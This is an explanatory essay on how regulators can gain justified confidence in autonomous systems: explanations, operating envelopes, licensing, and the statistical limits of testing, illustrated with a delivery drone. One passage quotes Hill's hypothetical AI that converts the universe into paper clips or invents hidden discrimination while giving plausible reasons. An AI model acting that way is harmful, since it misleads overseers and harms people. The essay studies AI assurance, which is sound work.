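# Explaining decisions or bounding behaviour: two bases for assuring that AI systems are safe

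## The argument and the terms it uses

Before an AI system acts on its own, somebody has to decide that it may. That person needs assurance, meaning justified confidence that the system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated context. Assurance is harder to get for a machine that chooses its own actions, because it will meet situations that nobody tried beforehand. According to one argument, developed largely in American defence research, people can have that confidence only if the machine explains its decisions or if those responsible for it know the limits within which its behaviour is predictable.

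A delivery drone shows the difficulty. As it arrives over a back garden at dusk, its camera picks up an upright shape at the landing spot, behind some washing on a line, which may be a person or a coat on a post. With no pilot watching, the drone can land, hover or carry the parcel home. Landing on somebody could injure them badly, but a drone that turns back at every doubtful shape will deliver very little. Months earlier, an official at the aviation regulator had to decide whether the whole fleet could make such choices, without ever having seen this garden.

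Verification is checking that a system meets its specification. Suppose the specification forbids the drone from descending whenever its software puts the chance of a person within five metres above one in a hundred. Engineers verify the drone by confirming that the software obeys this rule. Validation is checking that the specified system does what is needed in real use. A drone that passed verification could still fail validation. The software might obey the rule but put the chance at one in a thousand when a woman is crouching under an umbrella within that distance, or a child six metres away might run in during the descent.

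### Trustworthy, trusted and assured

People often say they want to trust such a machine, but "trust" can mean several things. David Tate distinguished these meanings in *Trust, Trustworthiness, and Assurance of AI and Autonomy* (2021), which he wrote for the Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA), a nonprofit that runs research centres for the US government.

On his definition, a system is trustworthy to the extent that it meets three conditions:

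1. Given correct use, it dependably does its intended job well.
2. Given correct use, it dependably avoids doing anything undesirable.
3. The people who are supposed to work with it dependably use it correctly.

Designers tend to forget the third condition. Tate's example is a self-driving car that relies on its driver to act decisively after hours of boredom. The same problem would arise if the drone passed doubtful shapes to a dispatcher who had been watching empty lawns for hours. Tate also cites software for reading medical images that helped doctors find cancers in controlled experiments but raised costs without improving detection in clinical practice.

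A trusted system is one that people are willing to rely on, whether or not they should. When American Airlines brought the Boeing 737 Max back into service, it publicised that the captain's wife and the first officer's mother were on the first flight. Tate notes that this was irrelevant to regulators, though it might well have swayed passengers.

A system is assured when the relevant authority has enough justified confidence in it to authorise its use in specified contexts. Whether the confidence is enough depends on who the authority is, how much confidence the risks and benefits call for, and how much the evidence supports. The drone could therefore be trustworthy without being assured, if it would never land on anyone but nobody can show that it wouldn't. Tate compares this situation to early civil engineering, when it was often easier to build a bridge than to know how much weight it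 would bear.

The evidence is usually set out in a safety case, also called an assurance case, which is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given environment. For the drone, the top claim might be that the fleet is safe enough for deliveries to suburban gardens. Narrower claims would support it, for instance that the camera software finds people in poor light and that dispatchers answer in time, each with its own evidence. Tate sees testing as the activity that produces this evidence. He also expects a different case at each decision point, since the grounds for a first flight over an empty test range are not enough for a flight over a street.

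### Where the argument came from

The Defense Science Board, a committee that gives the US Secretary of Defense independent advice, took up the subject twice. Its task force report *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012) described it partly as a problem for testers. No unmanned autonomous system had formally completed operational testing before going into the field, because the military had rushed prototypes into service for the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan. Testers were used to running a script, measuring the response and comparing it with a written specification. A machine that chooses its own way to a goal does not follow a script, so the task force wanted testers to be able to predict the machine's decisions and then collect enough data to check them.

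Test ranges took a cruder approach, confining each vehicle to a set area and a scripted path. If it strayed, they often aborted the test and in many cases damaged or destroyed the vehicle. This limits the vehicle's behaviour in a sense, but by removing most of its autonomy.

The task force also wanted research into making the basis of a machine's decisions clearer to its users. Its model for the tools test teams would need was Watson, the IBM program that played the quiz show *Jeopardy!* and displayed its best answer with the basis for it and a confidence level.

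Four years later, the Defense Science Board's *Summer Study on Autonomy* (2016) called for both explanations and limits. The Board wanted machines to operate reliably within an "envelope of competence", and wanted people to be able to tell when a machine had left it. It also wanted machines to be auditable, which meant keeping an unalterable and comprehensible record of the reasoning behind each action. The either-or form of the argument is less demanding because it requires only one of the two.

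IDA researchers then worked on the testing problem in more detail. Haugh, Sparrow and Tate (2018), in *The Status of Test, Evaluation, Verification, and Validation (TEV&V) of Autonomous Systems*, set out ten difficulties that autonomous systems create or make worse. They saw finding the limits of dependable performance as one purpose of explanation, so they did not treat explaining decisions and bounding behaviour as competing approaches either. Wojton, Porter and colleagues (2019), in *Operational Testing of Systems with Autonomy*, contrasted what we can assume about human decisions with what we can assume about a machine's. Porter, McAnally and colleagues (2020), in *Trustworthy Autonomy*, proposed a framework for testers, drawing on both Board studies and many other authors.

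The argument has many contributors, and no single one deserves credit for all of it. It is still current. *Safe and Effective* (2025), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, treats rigorous methods for assuring military AI as something yet to be established.

### The five premises

Put together from these sources, the argument runs as follows.

1. Anyone who delegates decisions to a system needs justified confidence about how it will act in situations nobody has tried.
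2. For people, vetting supplies that confidence.
3. Nobody can vet machines in that way.
4. Testing cannot cover the state space.
5. Only explanations or a known operating envelope can fill the gap.

Vetting means using an agent's training, examinations and record to judge how it will decide in cases it has not yet met. The state space is the set of all combinations of inputs, internal states and surroundings in which a system might have to act. An explanation is an account of why a system produced an output, given in terms a person can follow. An operating envelope is a set of conditions together with a claim about how the system behaves whenever those conditions hold. "Daylight and light wind" is therefore not a complete envelope without a claim about what the drone will do in those conditions.

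The first premise follows fairly directly from the definition of autonomy. In 2016 the Defense Science Board defined autonomy as the result of delegating a decision to an authorised entity that acts within specific boundaries. It classed a machine that follows fixed rules with no room for deviation as automated, not autonomous. A hoist that lowers parcels onto the same pad every morning is automated. The drone has to work out a course of action for a garden it has never visited. This ability makes it worth buying, but it also makes its past behaviour a weaker guide to its future behaviour than the hoist's would be. The premise requires confidence, not certainty, and on Tate's account the confidence required varies with the risks and benefits. A drone carrying blood to a remote clinic might therefore reasonably win approval on weaker evidence than one carrying shoes to a suburb.

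Wojton and colleagues come closest to stating premises 2 and 3 together. They write that if someone has survived to age 18, we can infer a good deal about that person's ability to get around. We are confident that the person can walk on sand, snow and asphalt because we are confident that he or she has a general method of walking. We cannot assume that an autonomous system has a general method, so we need evidence that it does.

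In their example, an examiner vetting a human courier sees the courier in a few situations and infers the rest from what she already knows about human beings. She would never think of testing whether the courier can recognise a person under an umbrella.

With machines, that background knowledge is missing or misleading. The Board warned in 2016 that a machine may have different sensors from its human teammates, and that its reasoning may take a "strikingly different path" from a person's. But parts of the same study count against premise 3. The Board remarked that humans are good models of learning systems that we do trust, and suggested that research on qualifying machines might start from how we qualify people. It also suggested giving human teammates a machine's training history, much as they might have a colleague's service record. Premise 3 is safest as the modest claim that the shortcuts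 that make vetting humans quick are not available for machines, and that it is an open question whether a longer process could replace them.

Premise 4 has the widest support. The Board accepted in 2016 that conventional testing cannot check a system's response to every possible input, and Haugh and colleagues describe an "exploding state space". Neither concludes that testing is useless.

The remaining premise, premise 5, is the one the argument depends on most. The argument lists the possible sources of confidence, eliminates vetting and exhaustive testing, and keeps what remains, so it works only if the list is complete.

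Porter and colleagues give a good reason for including explanation on the list. If a system is a black box, so that nobody can see how it reaches its decisions, testers cannot infer from the scenarios they ran how it will behave in the ones they did not. They propose a checked model of what actually causes the system's decisions. Testers may have to build that model themselves, and it need not be a self-explanation, which is the system's own account of its decision.

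Haugh and colleagues discuss several other candidates. Developers can use formal methods to prove that software has some property, for example that a weapon cannot fire while its turret is rotating. They can also add a runtime monitor, a separate component that watches the system during operation and triggers an intervention when bad behaviour is imminent. Someone defending premise 5 can accommodate both, because a proof or a monitor supports a claim about what the system does under given conditions, and such a claim belongs to an operating envelope.

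Evidence about how developers built the system is harder to fit under either basis. Haugh and colleagues want testers to verify and validate the training data, the examples from which a system learned. They mention image-analysis software that had "learned" to tell American from Russian military equipment by whether the picture was brightly lit. Suppose somebody checks the drone's training pictures and finds people in every posture, season and light. That would give some reason for confidence about the shape behind the washing, without explaining a decision or stating a limit. It may be a weak reason on its own, but it is a third kind of ground, which premise 5 currently omits.

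The US Department of Defense's *DT&E of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025), on developmental test and evaluation, covers runtime assurance, adversarial testing, cognitive instrumentation (measuring a system's internal states), quantified risks and task-by-task certification.

### Drone X and drone Y

Premise 5 implies that explanations or an envelope are necessary, but not that either is sufficient. A thought experiment helps to separate necessity from sufficiency.

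Drone X explains every decision truthfully, in terms a person can follow, but nobody knows its limits. Drone Y explains nothing, but the regulator knows that it behaves predictably under stated conditions: in daylight, over open and level ground, with wind below eight metres per second, it never descends within five metres of a person.

Suppose X lands in the garden and reports that it treated the shape as a post because the shape had not moved for four seconds and gave off little heat. The official can judge whether that was a good reason. She can see that somebody standing still in a thick coat would also be treated as a post, and she can have the rule changed before anyone gets hurt. After ten thousand such reports she may start to notice patterns and make forecasts from them, but she cannot conclude that X will act in the next garden only on reasons she has already heard. A truthful account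 of a bad landing also does nothing to prevent it unless the account comes before the descent and somebody has time to object, in which case the drone needs a supervisor again.

She can write a permit for Y. Within the conditions, she can conclude that the drone will keep its distance from people, even in gardens that nobody has photographed, because the claim covers every case in which the conditions hold. She can't conclude anything about dusk, so her permit would not let Y fly on the evening in question. If Y drops a parcel into a pond on a calm, bright morning, she will get no explanation from it. She also has to make sure that somebody notices when the wind reaches nine metres per second. Predictability is not the same as safety, since a drone that always lands on whatever is below it is perfectly predictable. Y's envelope is useful because she can accept the behaviour it specifies.

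Which drone she should prefer depends on facts that the thought experiment leaves out, including how often deliveries fall outside Y's conditions and how much harm X could do before its explanations exposed a fault.

The example also stipulates that X is truthful and that Y's limits are known, but a real developer would have to establish both. Haugh and colleagues point out that software that reports its own reasons would itself need verification and validation. If premise 4 is right, the developer cannot find Y's limits by testing it in every garden.

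## How people are vetted, and whether machines can be

The official deciding on the drone fleet would have an easier job if the applicants were human couriers. She could check their records, set an exam, watch each one make a few deliveries and issue permits. Premise 2 of the argument is that such vetting gives good grounds for confidence in people, and Premise 3 is that nobody can do the same for machines. Premise 2 is fairly well supported, though for reasons that have little to do with people's ability to explain themselves. Premise 3 is defensible only in a weaker form.

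### Knowing what and knowing why

Roff and Danks (2018), in *Trust but Verify*, asked what it would take for soldiers to trust an autonomous weapon, and distinguished two kinds of trust. In their slides on the same subject, *How to (Not) Trust an Autonomous Weapons System*, they call these "thin" and "thick" trust. Thin trust comes from knowing what something will do. It requires only predictability and reliability, so it can apply to any artefact, but only in contexts people already know. Thick trust comes from knowing why a person acts, which means understanding their values, beliefs and dispositions. Someone who understands these can work out what the person will probably do in a context new to both of them.

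Soldiers need only thin trust in a lorry. If it starts every morning, the only explanation that matters is how the engine works. They need thick trust in one another because a battlefield changes quickly and training cannot cover every situation.

Roff and Danks discuss weapons that select and attack targets without a human operator, respond to changes of context and make plans that reach beyond the immediate goal. They expected such weapons in the near future and thought neither kind of trust would fit them. Such a weapon can do something new even in a familiar context, so soldiers will find it hard to predict. It also has no human beliefs or desires, so the ideas soldiers use to understand each other may not apply to it, especially if it learns. Paradoxically, at least for the near future, the more autonomy a weapon has, the less soldiers can trust it.

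The two kinds of trust match the two bases in premise 5: an operating envelope supports thin trust, and explanations support thick trust.

Understanding why a machine acts may not require crediting it with beliefs, so this step in the reasoning is open to doubt. An engineer who knows that the drone's software treats anything warm and moving as a person can use that purely mechanical account to predict some of its mistakes in gardens it has never visited. It is harder to say whether anyone can produce such an account for a complicated learned system.

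Roff and Danks propose three remedies and suggest that armies may need all of them. An army could give each weapon a specialist handler, much as it does with dogs. It could train the weapon together with the whole unit, in boot camp or on low-stakes missions. Or it could change how it develops and buys weapons, so that everyone involved understands them and their uses. None of these proposals has been trialled. The handler is the most interesting of the three, because a dog does not have human reasons either, and handlers still learn to anticipate a particular dog through long acquaintance. The comparison is weaker for weapons whose software a developer can replace overnight, since the handler would then in effect be working with a different dog.

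### What a driving test measures

Most driving tests check eyesight, knowledge of the rules and the physical skills of handling a car, according to Michael Sivak and Brandon Schoettle's University of Michigan paper, *Driver’s licenses for self-driving cars*. An examiner may see a candidate for less than an hour, on dry roads, but the licence also allows them to drive in fog and snow, and on streets where a child might run after a ball. Licensing authorities also consider evidence such as the applicant's age, a driving course and any previous licences, as Tate, Grier and colleagues (2016) note in *A Framework for Evidence-Based Licensure of Adaptive Autonomous Systems*, written at IDA. They add that a licence reflects enough assurance for the purpose at hand, never proof beyond all doubt.

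Military pilots qualify in a similar way. *Certifying an Autonomous System to Complete Tasks Currently Reserved for Qualified Pilots*, a dissertation supervised by Huan Xu at the University of Maryland, contrasts how naval aviation clears aircraft for flight with how it qualifies pilots. Officials clear an aircraft through an engineering process of reducing risks. Qualifying a pilot is "largely a trust process", in which a commanding officer relies on the pilot's judgement in abnormal conditions, even though the officer cannot have watched the pilot in all of them.

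Much of what a driving examiner infers from a pass comes from what she knew beforehand, as some invented numbers show. Suppose some candidates have a general method of driving, which also works in snow, and the rest have a patchwork of habits that covers only what they have practised. Nine in ten candidates with a general method pass the test, and so do six in ten with a patchwork. If 95 per cent of human candidates have a general method, then about 97 per cent of those who pass have one (0.95 × 0.9 = 0.855, against 0.05 × 0.6 = 0.03). A pass therefore raises the examiner's confidence that a candidate has a general method by only about two percentage points.

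Now a machine takes the same test and gets the same score. The examiner doesn't know which sort of machine it is, so she starts out 50 per cent confident that it isn't a patchwork, and a pass raises her confidence only to 60 per cent. If the developer trained the machine on the exact manoeuvres in the test, so that a patchwork would also pass nine times in ten, a pass leaves her confidence at 50 per cent.

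The examiner would do better to test machines with surprises. Suppose 99 in 100 patchworks fail such a test, while nine in ten machines with a general method pass. A pass would then raise her confidence that a machine has a general method from 50 per cent to about 99. Tate and colleagues likewise write that, as with human trainees, much of the confidence comes from seeing appropriate responses to unforeseen situations. Vetting a machine is therefore possible in principle, but the examiner has to think of the surprises, and the test has to supply the confidence that an examiner of humans mostly has before testing.

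Practice in one set of conditions is also a weaker guide to how a machine will perform in others. A teenager who drives all summer will be somewhat better prepared for winter. Fortune (2015) reported the argument that driving in good conditions did not make Google's driverless cars better in rough ones, and that improvement had to come from the manufacturer as a software upgrade. The magazine acknowledged that machine learning could change this. Training a system in one set of conditions can now improve its performance in others, but developers have to check how much, whereas a driving instructor can largely assume that a student's practice will carry over.

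Xu's research group has tried the comparison on a real aircraft. The group broke down the steps qualified helicopter pilots take to land into formally verifiable specifications, and examined how an autonomous system performed in flight tests. The system completed the task under controlled conditions, but could not do so in conditions nobody had anticipated, where a pilot would have used judgement. Xu concludes that any effective certification must include atypical conditions. This was one system doing one task, but a commanding officer would have been wrong to infer from its landings in controlled conditions that it could also handle unanticipated ones.

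### A thousand people and a thousand copies

People and machines also differ in how failures are distributed across many operators. Suppose 1,000 human couriers each have a 0.001 probability of making a dangerous mistake in a particular situation, such as when a tablecloth on a clothesline hides a child, and that their mistakes are independent. On average, one courier will fail. If 1,000 identical drones with the same individual probability of failure replace them, the expected number of failures is still one. But if the drones all face exactly the same inputs, they will all behave the same way, so either none will fail or all will.

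| | 1,000 independent operators | 1,000 identical copies |
|---|---|---|
| Expected failures | 1 | 1 |
| Chance of no failures | about 37% | 99.9% |
| Chance of ten or more failures | about 1 in 9 million | 1 in 1,000 |
| Chance that all fail | 1 in 10³⁰⁰⁰ | 1 in 1,000 |
| Standard deviation | about 1 | about 32 |

The probability of 0.001 means something different in the second column. The software either has the fault or it doesn't, and the figure measures the official's uncertainty about whether it does.

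Real fleets fall somewhere between the columns, because no two gardens look exactly the same on camera. If n operators each fail with probability p, and any two of them have correlation ρ between their failures, the variance of the number of failures is np(1 − p)[1 + (n − 1)ρ]. With 1,000 operators and p = 0.001, a correlation of only 0.1 raises the standard deviation from 1 to about 10 but leaves the average unchanged, so an official who looks only at the average failure rate would miss the increase.

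Copying also affects how much evidence a good record provides. If 1,000 couriers handle the hidden child safely, the official has seen 1,000 separate judgements, whereas 1,000 copies handling the identical scene safely show her the same judgement repeated. The fleet's record becomes informative only as the copies encounter different gardens.

Copies do have advantages. The official can examine one drone and learn about all of them, while each courier needs a separate exam, and a developer who finds a fault can correct it in every drone in an afternoon. People's mistakes aren't fully independent either. Everyone gets tired at night, and a well-hidden hole in a lawn will catch most couriers. But people have had a very long time to learn which faults they share, and have designed roads, shifts and warning signs around them. Nobody has that experience of a new fleet's faults when it first takes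 off.

### People cannot fully explain themselves either

The case for vetting people has so far depended little on their explanations, which is fortunate because psychologists have found that people often do not know why they did something.

In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) reviewed earlier experiments and added several of their own. In one, they set out four identical pairs of nylon stockings in a shop and asked 52 passers-by which pair was the best quality. The passers-by chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. When asked for their reasons, none mentioned position, and when the researchers raised it directly, virtually all denied that it had mattered.

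In another experiment, 81 students memorised pairs of words such as "ocean" and "moon" and later had to name, among other things, a detergent. Memorising the pairs raised the frequency of the answers they were meant to prompt, such as Tide, from 10 to 20 per cent. The students could remember nearly all the pairs but almost never gave them as a reason. They said that Tide was the best-known brand, or that their mothers used it.

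Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people who explain their own behaviour often consult a theory about what would plausibly cause it, rather than observing the actual cause. In another study that supports this, they had 152 students read a harrowing scene from a novel, with or without certain passages. Cutting the passages made no detectable difference to the scene's emotional effect, yet 86 per cent of those who had read one of them, a description of a messy crib, said it had made the scene more powerful. Students who had not read the passages predicted much the same effects as those who had read them reported, so both groups were apparently guessing.

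Nisbett and Wilson acknowledged that they had chosen situations in which they expected people to be wrong, and that some of the shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish. They also said that people report accurately when the true cause is noticeable and plausible. Other psychologists have since argued that people have more access to the causes of their behaviour than Nisbett and Wilson thought.

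In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) found a way to catch people explaining choices they had not made. An experimenter showed each of 120 participants 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face was more attractive. In three of the trials, the experimenter used a conjuring trick to hand over the rejected photograph, then asked why the participant had chosen it. Participants noticed the swap at once in 46 of 354 such trials, or 13 per cent. Including swaps detected later, such as those mentioned in an interview afterwards, they noticed at most 26 per cent. They were no more likely to notice when the two faces looked less alike.

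Participants explained these choices as confidently as the ones they had made, and with as much detail and emotion. Some cited features that only the wrong face had, such as dark hair when they had picked the blonde woman. A few reasons fit the original choice instead. One man holding the picture of a solemn woman said he had liked her smile. Hall et al. (2010), in *Magic at the Marketplace*, got similar results with jam and tea. People noticed no more than a third of the swaps overall, and no more than half even when the experimenters had swapped cinnamon-apple jam for bitter grapefruit.

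Choosing between two jams is a long way from landing a helicopter, and a pilot who aborts a landing because a warning light came on is citing just the sort of noticeable and plausible cause that people tend to report correctly. But the experiments do rule out one simple defence of premise 2, that we can rely on people because they can tell us what moved them. (Whether language models' reports on themselves do any better needs evidence of its own.)

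Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2018), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, argue that critics of opaque machines apply a double standard. Their main example is a House of Lords committee, which in 2018 called it unacceptable to deploy AI with a substantial effect on someone's life unless it could give a full and satisfactory explanation of its decisions, even if this delayed useful systems. Zerilli and colleagues point out that judges and loan officers cannot meet that standard either, because they rely partly on hunches and often invent their reasons afterwards. If Mary stays at home on a Saturday night, people accept the explanation that she is saving for a house, without needing a description of her neurons. Zerilli and colleagues think machines should give explanations at the same everyday level, and they support a right to receive one.

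An article in The Psychologist on related research discussed people's mistaken belief that they understand human decision-makers, and suggested that a solid track record should reassure us about either a person or an algorithm.

In *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, Scott Hill does not dispute that people are opaque, but he argues that the nature of the hidden processes is what matters. In people, these processes are stable and similar across individuals because they evolved slowly in similar environments. AI systems change fast, learn from very different data and have different goals, so a machine may offer a reason as plausible as a human's while the process behind it leads to something no human would do. Hill gives an extreme example, a machine that turns the universe into paper clips, and an everyday one, software that invents new and well-hidden forms of discrimination.

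Hill asserts these differences but does not measure them. He also concedes that the difference might disappear if there were only one kind of opaque AI, if it changed as slowly as humans do, and if people had watched it for a long time and found it as predictable as a human. A regulator could get somewhat closer to those conditions by approving one version of the drone's software, forbidding changes and monitoring it.

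On this reading, vetting a human draws mainly on three things: a track record, a nature that the examiner shares, and accountability. The choice-blindness experiments do not undermine any of them. A machine can acquire a track record if its developer doesn't keep changing it, but it does not share the examiner's nature. Accountability gives people a reason to be careful even in situations no examiner thought of, since a naval pilot is ultimately responsible for the aircraft, and a courier who hurts someone may lose the job or go to prison. Withdrawing a drone's permit, however, will not make the drone more careful. The law can penalise the company that built it, which gives the company a reason to look for faults, but the official still has to find out whether the company looked hard enough.

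Zerilli and colleagues are therefore right that demanding complete explanations holds machines to an unfair standard, at least in the cases they discuss, where someone refused bail or a loan wants grounds for an appeal. The drone official, however, wants to predict behaviour in gardens that nobody has tried. She can reasonably ask for more evidence about a machine than about a person, because she knows less about it to begin with.

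### Licences for machines

Several groups have proposed licensing machines anyway. The most detailed scheme is evidence-based licensure, from Tate and colleagues. They observe that an ordinary machine only needs to carry out commands faithfully, while vetting an autonomous one requires evidence that it will "dependably command itself".

1. Developers write down explicit claims about how the system will behave and in which conditions, with broad claims resting on narrower ones as in any safety case.
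2. For each claim, engineers build a "normative oracle", a way of scoring behaviour against an independent standard. It comprises an answer key, a grader and a score. The oracle does not have to know the best action. Choosing a good path over rough ground is difficult, but anyone can tell that a vehicle has got stuck.
3. Testers run the actual software in simulated surroundings, then in the actual machine, and score what it does. They add other evidence, such as mathematical proofs, the way the developers worked and the system's operating history.
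4. They argue from this evidence to each claim, and the authority certifies the claims it finds convincing.
5. The authority licenses the system for particular missions in particular conditions, and extends the licence as evidence accumulates.
6. Monitoring continues in service. When the system changes, whether through an upgrade or through its own learning, testers check it again and the authority issues a new licence.

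Tate and colleagues illustrate the fifth step with a reconnaissance drone that plans its own flight path. Strong wind pushes it off course and makes its speed estimates unreliable, which is dangerous near trees and utility poles. Its first licence might cover light wind over flat ground. Later licences could allow stronger wind or obstructed ground, but not both together, and a general licence would come last. If a system that learns gets worse, its operators may be able to reset it to its original state.

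The scheme had large gaps, which its designers listed. They had no reliable way to turn requirements in ordinary language into oracles, or to combine licences for separate parts into a licence for the whole. The checks can also contain mistakes. Engineers on the Boeing 787 built a check for misaligned data packets into the software that dealt with the misalignment, but set no standard for how well that software should work, so they did not know how often packets were misaligned or how long the system took to recover. The IDA researchers judged in 2016 that testing methods were not yet good enough for fielding systems that learn.

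Tate (2019) makes clear in *Assured Dependability for Autonomous Systems*, a later summary of the scheme, that good results alone would not earn a licence. Suppose a vehicle drives into a tree. It may have failed to see the tree, failed to recognise it as one, failed to register that trees are solid or failed to plan a way round it, or it may have hit the tree to avoid something worse. Testers need instruments to distinguish these possibilities, because the case for trusting the vehicle in untested situations is that it consistently acts "for the right reasons". Licensing therefore doesn't avoid premise 5, since the limits on the licence are an operating envelope and the instruments supply a form of explanation. But the scheme also admits evidence about how developers built the system, which premise 5 leaves out.

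Other proposals stay closer to the driving test. Axios' *The case for certifying AVs before they take to the road* (2019) described a programme in which a self-driving car would pass a series of checks, with simulations, road tests and review by an outside body, as drivers, pilots and ship's officers already do. Pfotenhauer, Wentland and colleagues (2026), in *Driver's licenses for autonomous systems*, suggest that routines such as driving exams may do more than technical checklists to build trust in autonomous systems. That may well be true, since most people are more familiar with driving tests than with technical checklists. But people can come to trust a system more without it being any better assured. If the public assumes that a machine's licence implies everything a human's does, it will trust the machine too much.

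A licence for the delivery drone might name one version of the software, parcels under two kilograms, level gardens, daylight, a wind limit and a dispatcher who answers within ten seconds. The authority would be certifying that it had found the evidence good enough for the risk within those terms. It would not know whether a rare combination of laundry, shadows and a child could trigger a fault shared by every drone in the fleet. Henry Liu, who has proposed a driver's test for automated vehicles, said a basic competence test should be "small cake" for any company ready to deploy at scale, but acknowledged that no test could prevent every crash (Fortune, 2024). When the developer releases a new version of the software, the authority will have to decide how much of its evidence still applies.

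## Why testing alone cannot establish safety

The aviation regulator could test the delivery drone without knowing how it works inside, by having it land in a great many gardens and counting the injuries. Such testing falls short mainly because dangerous failures are rare and because tests differ from real use. As premise 4 states, tests can never cover the state space, but this matters chiefly because it forces testers to rely on samples. Samples can still be informative, as when opinion pollsters learn a good deal about the electorate from a thousand voters.

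### Too many cases to try

Suppose 20 conditions affect a landing, such as the wind, the light, the slope of the lawn and the laundry on the washing line, and each can take five values. That gives 5²⁰ combinations, or about 95 trillion. A simulator that ran one landing a second would need about three million years to simulate them all, and adding another condition with five values would raise that to 15 million years.

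*Assessing the Quality of Decision-making by Autonomous Systems* (Sparrow, Tate and colleagues, 2018) explains why this problem is much worse for autonomous systems than for older machines. An anti-lock brake compares a simple sensor reading with a threshold, so engineers can test it in the ordinary way. An autonomous system combines its current inputs with its memory, builds a model of its surroundings and works out possible actions instead of choosing from a list. If a person shares the decisions, the number of possible states grows even faster. If the machine goes on learning in service, testers can hardly predict which states it might reach.

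Engineers often test a system at a few points in a range of conditions and infer how it will behave between them. If a bridge holds at ten tonnes and at thirty, it will hold at twenty. This rarely works for software. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) pointed out in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that software fails because of particular, non-obvious combinations of events, and seldom because of too much of any one stress. A drone might cope with dusk, wind and washing on a line separately, but fail when a white sheet blows across its camera at dusk.

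Random sampling avoids that difficulty. A pollster's margin of error depends on how many voters she asks and hardly at all on how many there are. But she has to sample from the people who will actually vote. Likewise, testers have to draw cases in proportion to how often each will come up in use. Sparrow and colleagues think that nobody is likely to know those proportions for an autonomous system, even when no enemy is trying to change them.

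### How many clean trials it takes

Even if the official knew the proportions exactly, rare failures would defeat her. Assume that the drone has the same probability p of hurting someone at every landing, and that the landings are independent. The chance of n landings in a row without an injury is (1 − p)ⁿ, which for small p is very nearly e⁻ⁿᵖ. After n clean landings, she can reject any value of p that would have produced such a run less than 5 per cent of the time. The borderline value is where

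e⁻ⁿᵖ = 0.05, so np = ln 20 ≈ 3, and p ≈ 3/n.

At 95 per cent confidence, n tests without a failure support a failure rate no higher than about 3/n. After 300 clean landings, the drone might still hurt someone once in 100 landings. Lowering the limit to one in a million takes three million clean landings. One failure during the tests raises the 3 in the formula to 4.7, and two raise it to 6.3. The confidence level means that a drone with a failure rate above the limit would have had at least a 95 per cent chance of failing during the tests, not that the drone is 95 per cent likely to be safe.

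Kalra and Paddock (2016) applied this reasoning to self-driving cars in *Driving to Safety*, a report from the American research organisation RAND. Crashes in the United States killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles driven in 2013. Dividing 3 by that rate gives 275 million miles, the distance a fleet would have to drive without a death to show that it was no worse than human drivers. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

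| | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human rate per 100 million miles | 1.09 | 77 | 190 |
| Failure-free miles to show a rate no worse | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Miles to measure that rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Miles to show that a car is safer than human drivers, if it is 20% safer | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

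All the mileages are for 95 per cent confidence, and the mileage in the last row gives an 80 per cent chance of showing that the safer car is safer. If its death rate were only 5 per cent lower, the test would need 215 billion miles instead of 11 billion. Safety takes longer to measure as cars become safer, because there are fewer failures to count. The human benchmark also changes, and was 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994.

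Aviation has a much stricter target of fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours for critical equipment. Littlewood and Strigini did not consider this excessive, since a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would still have about a one-in-ten chance of such a failure over 30 years. But to show by the 3/n rule that equipment meets this target, testers would need three billion failure-free hours, or about 340,000 years with a single aircraft.

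In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA researchers Butler and Finelli set a similar target of one failure in a billion ten-hour flights. They calculated that one copy of such a system would run for an average of 1.1 million years before failing. With 10,000 copies running at once, testers would still wait an average of 114 years for the first failure.

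Butler and Finelli then examined ways engineers hoped to avoid the wait. One was to repair each bug as it appeared and extrapolate the improvement. When they did this with data from six experimental programs, they found that reaching just the last bug that had to be fixed would have taken between 45,000 and 680,000 years. Another was to run the tests faster than real time. This can help with a system that receives one input a day, but it helps less with flight controls, which process ten or more a second.

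Testing tends to reveal large faults first, so debugging brings diminishing returns. In one command and control system that Littlewood and Strigini studied, increasing the total running time nearly twelvefold lengthened the average time between failures less than fourfold. In data from some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of running.

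Another idea was to have several teams write the same program separately and let the programs vote. If the programs failed independently, combining a few mediocre ones would produce a very reliable system. Both papers reject the assumption of independence. In experiments, voting improved reliability much less than independence would imply, partly because some inputs are hard for every program. For example, a child behind a tablecloth would probably be hard for all of them.

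Littlewood and Strigini also put the question in terms of belief. Someone who initially knows nothing about a system and sees it run for t₀ hours without failure should assign a probability of t₀/(t₀ + t) to its running for another t hours without failure. After 1,000 failure-free hours, there is an even chance of another 1,000 and a one-in-ten chance of another 9,000. An even chance of another billion requires a billion failure-free hours of observation. Anyone who expects a million hours after testing for 1,000 must have more or less expected a million before the test.

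### When tests differ from use

All of these calculations assume that the tests are a fair sample of the conditions the system will meet in service. Suppose the drone injures someone once in a million landings in clear gardens and once in a thousand where washing is hanging out. If 1 per cent of the test gardens have washing in them, the drone will cause about 11 injuries per million landings in testing. If 10 per cent of customers' gardens do, the same software will cause about 101 per million in service, about nine times the rate in testing.

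The software usually changes too. In *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems*, a proposal for the US Department of Defense, Kapusta, Jin and colleagues (2025) expect performance to change after deployment as developers update a system, as it learns or as circumstances shift. On the strictest view, every update sets n back to zero. There is a case for this view because, as Littlewood and Strigini noted, a repair can introduce a new fault of any severity, and the only apparent way to gain confidence in the repair is to run the software for a long time again. A developer who issues an update every month will never build up much evidence of safety by this method.

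#### The human filter

Developers almost always begin testing self-driving cars with a trained operator on board, who takes over when a crash looks likely. This prevents accidents, but it also keeps many of the car's faults out of the accident record. Philip Koopman, an engineer who specialises in the safety of such cars, has called this problem the "human filter".

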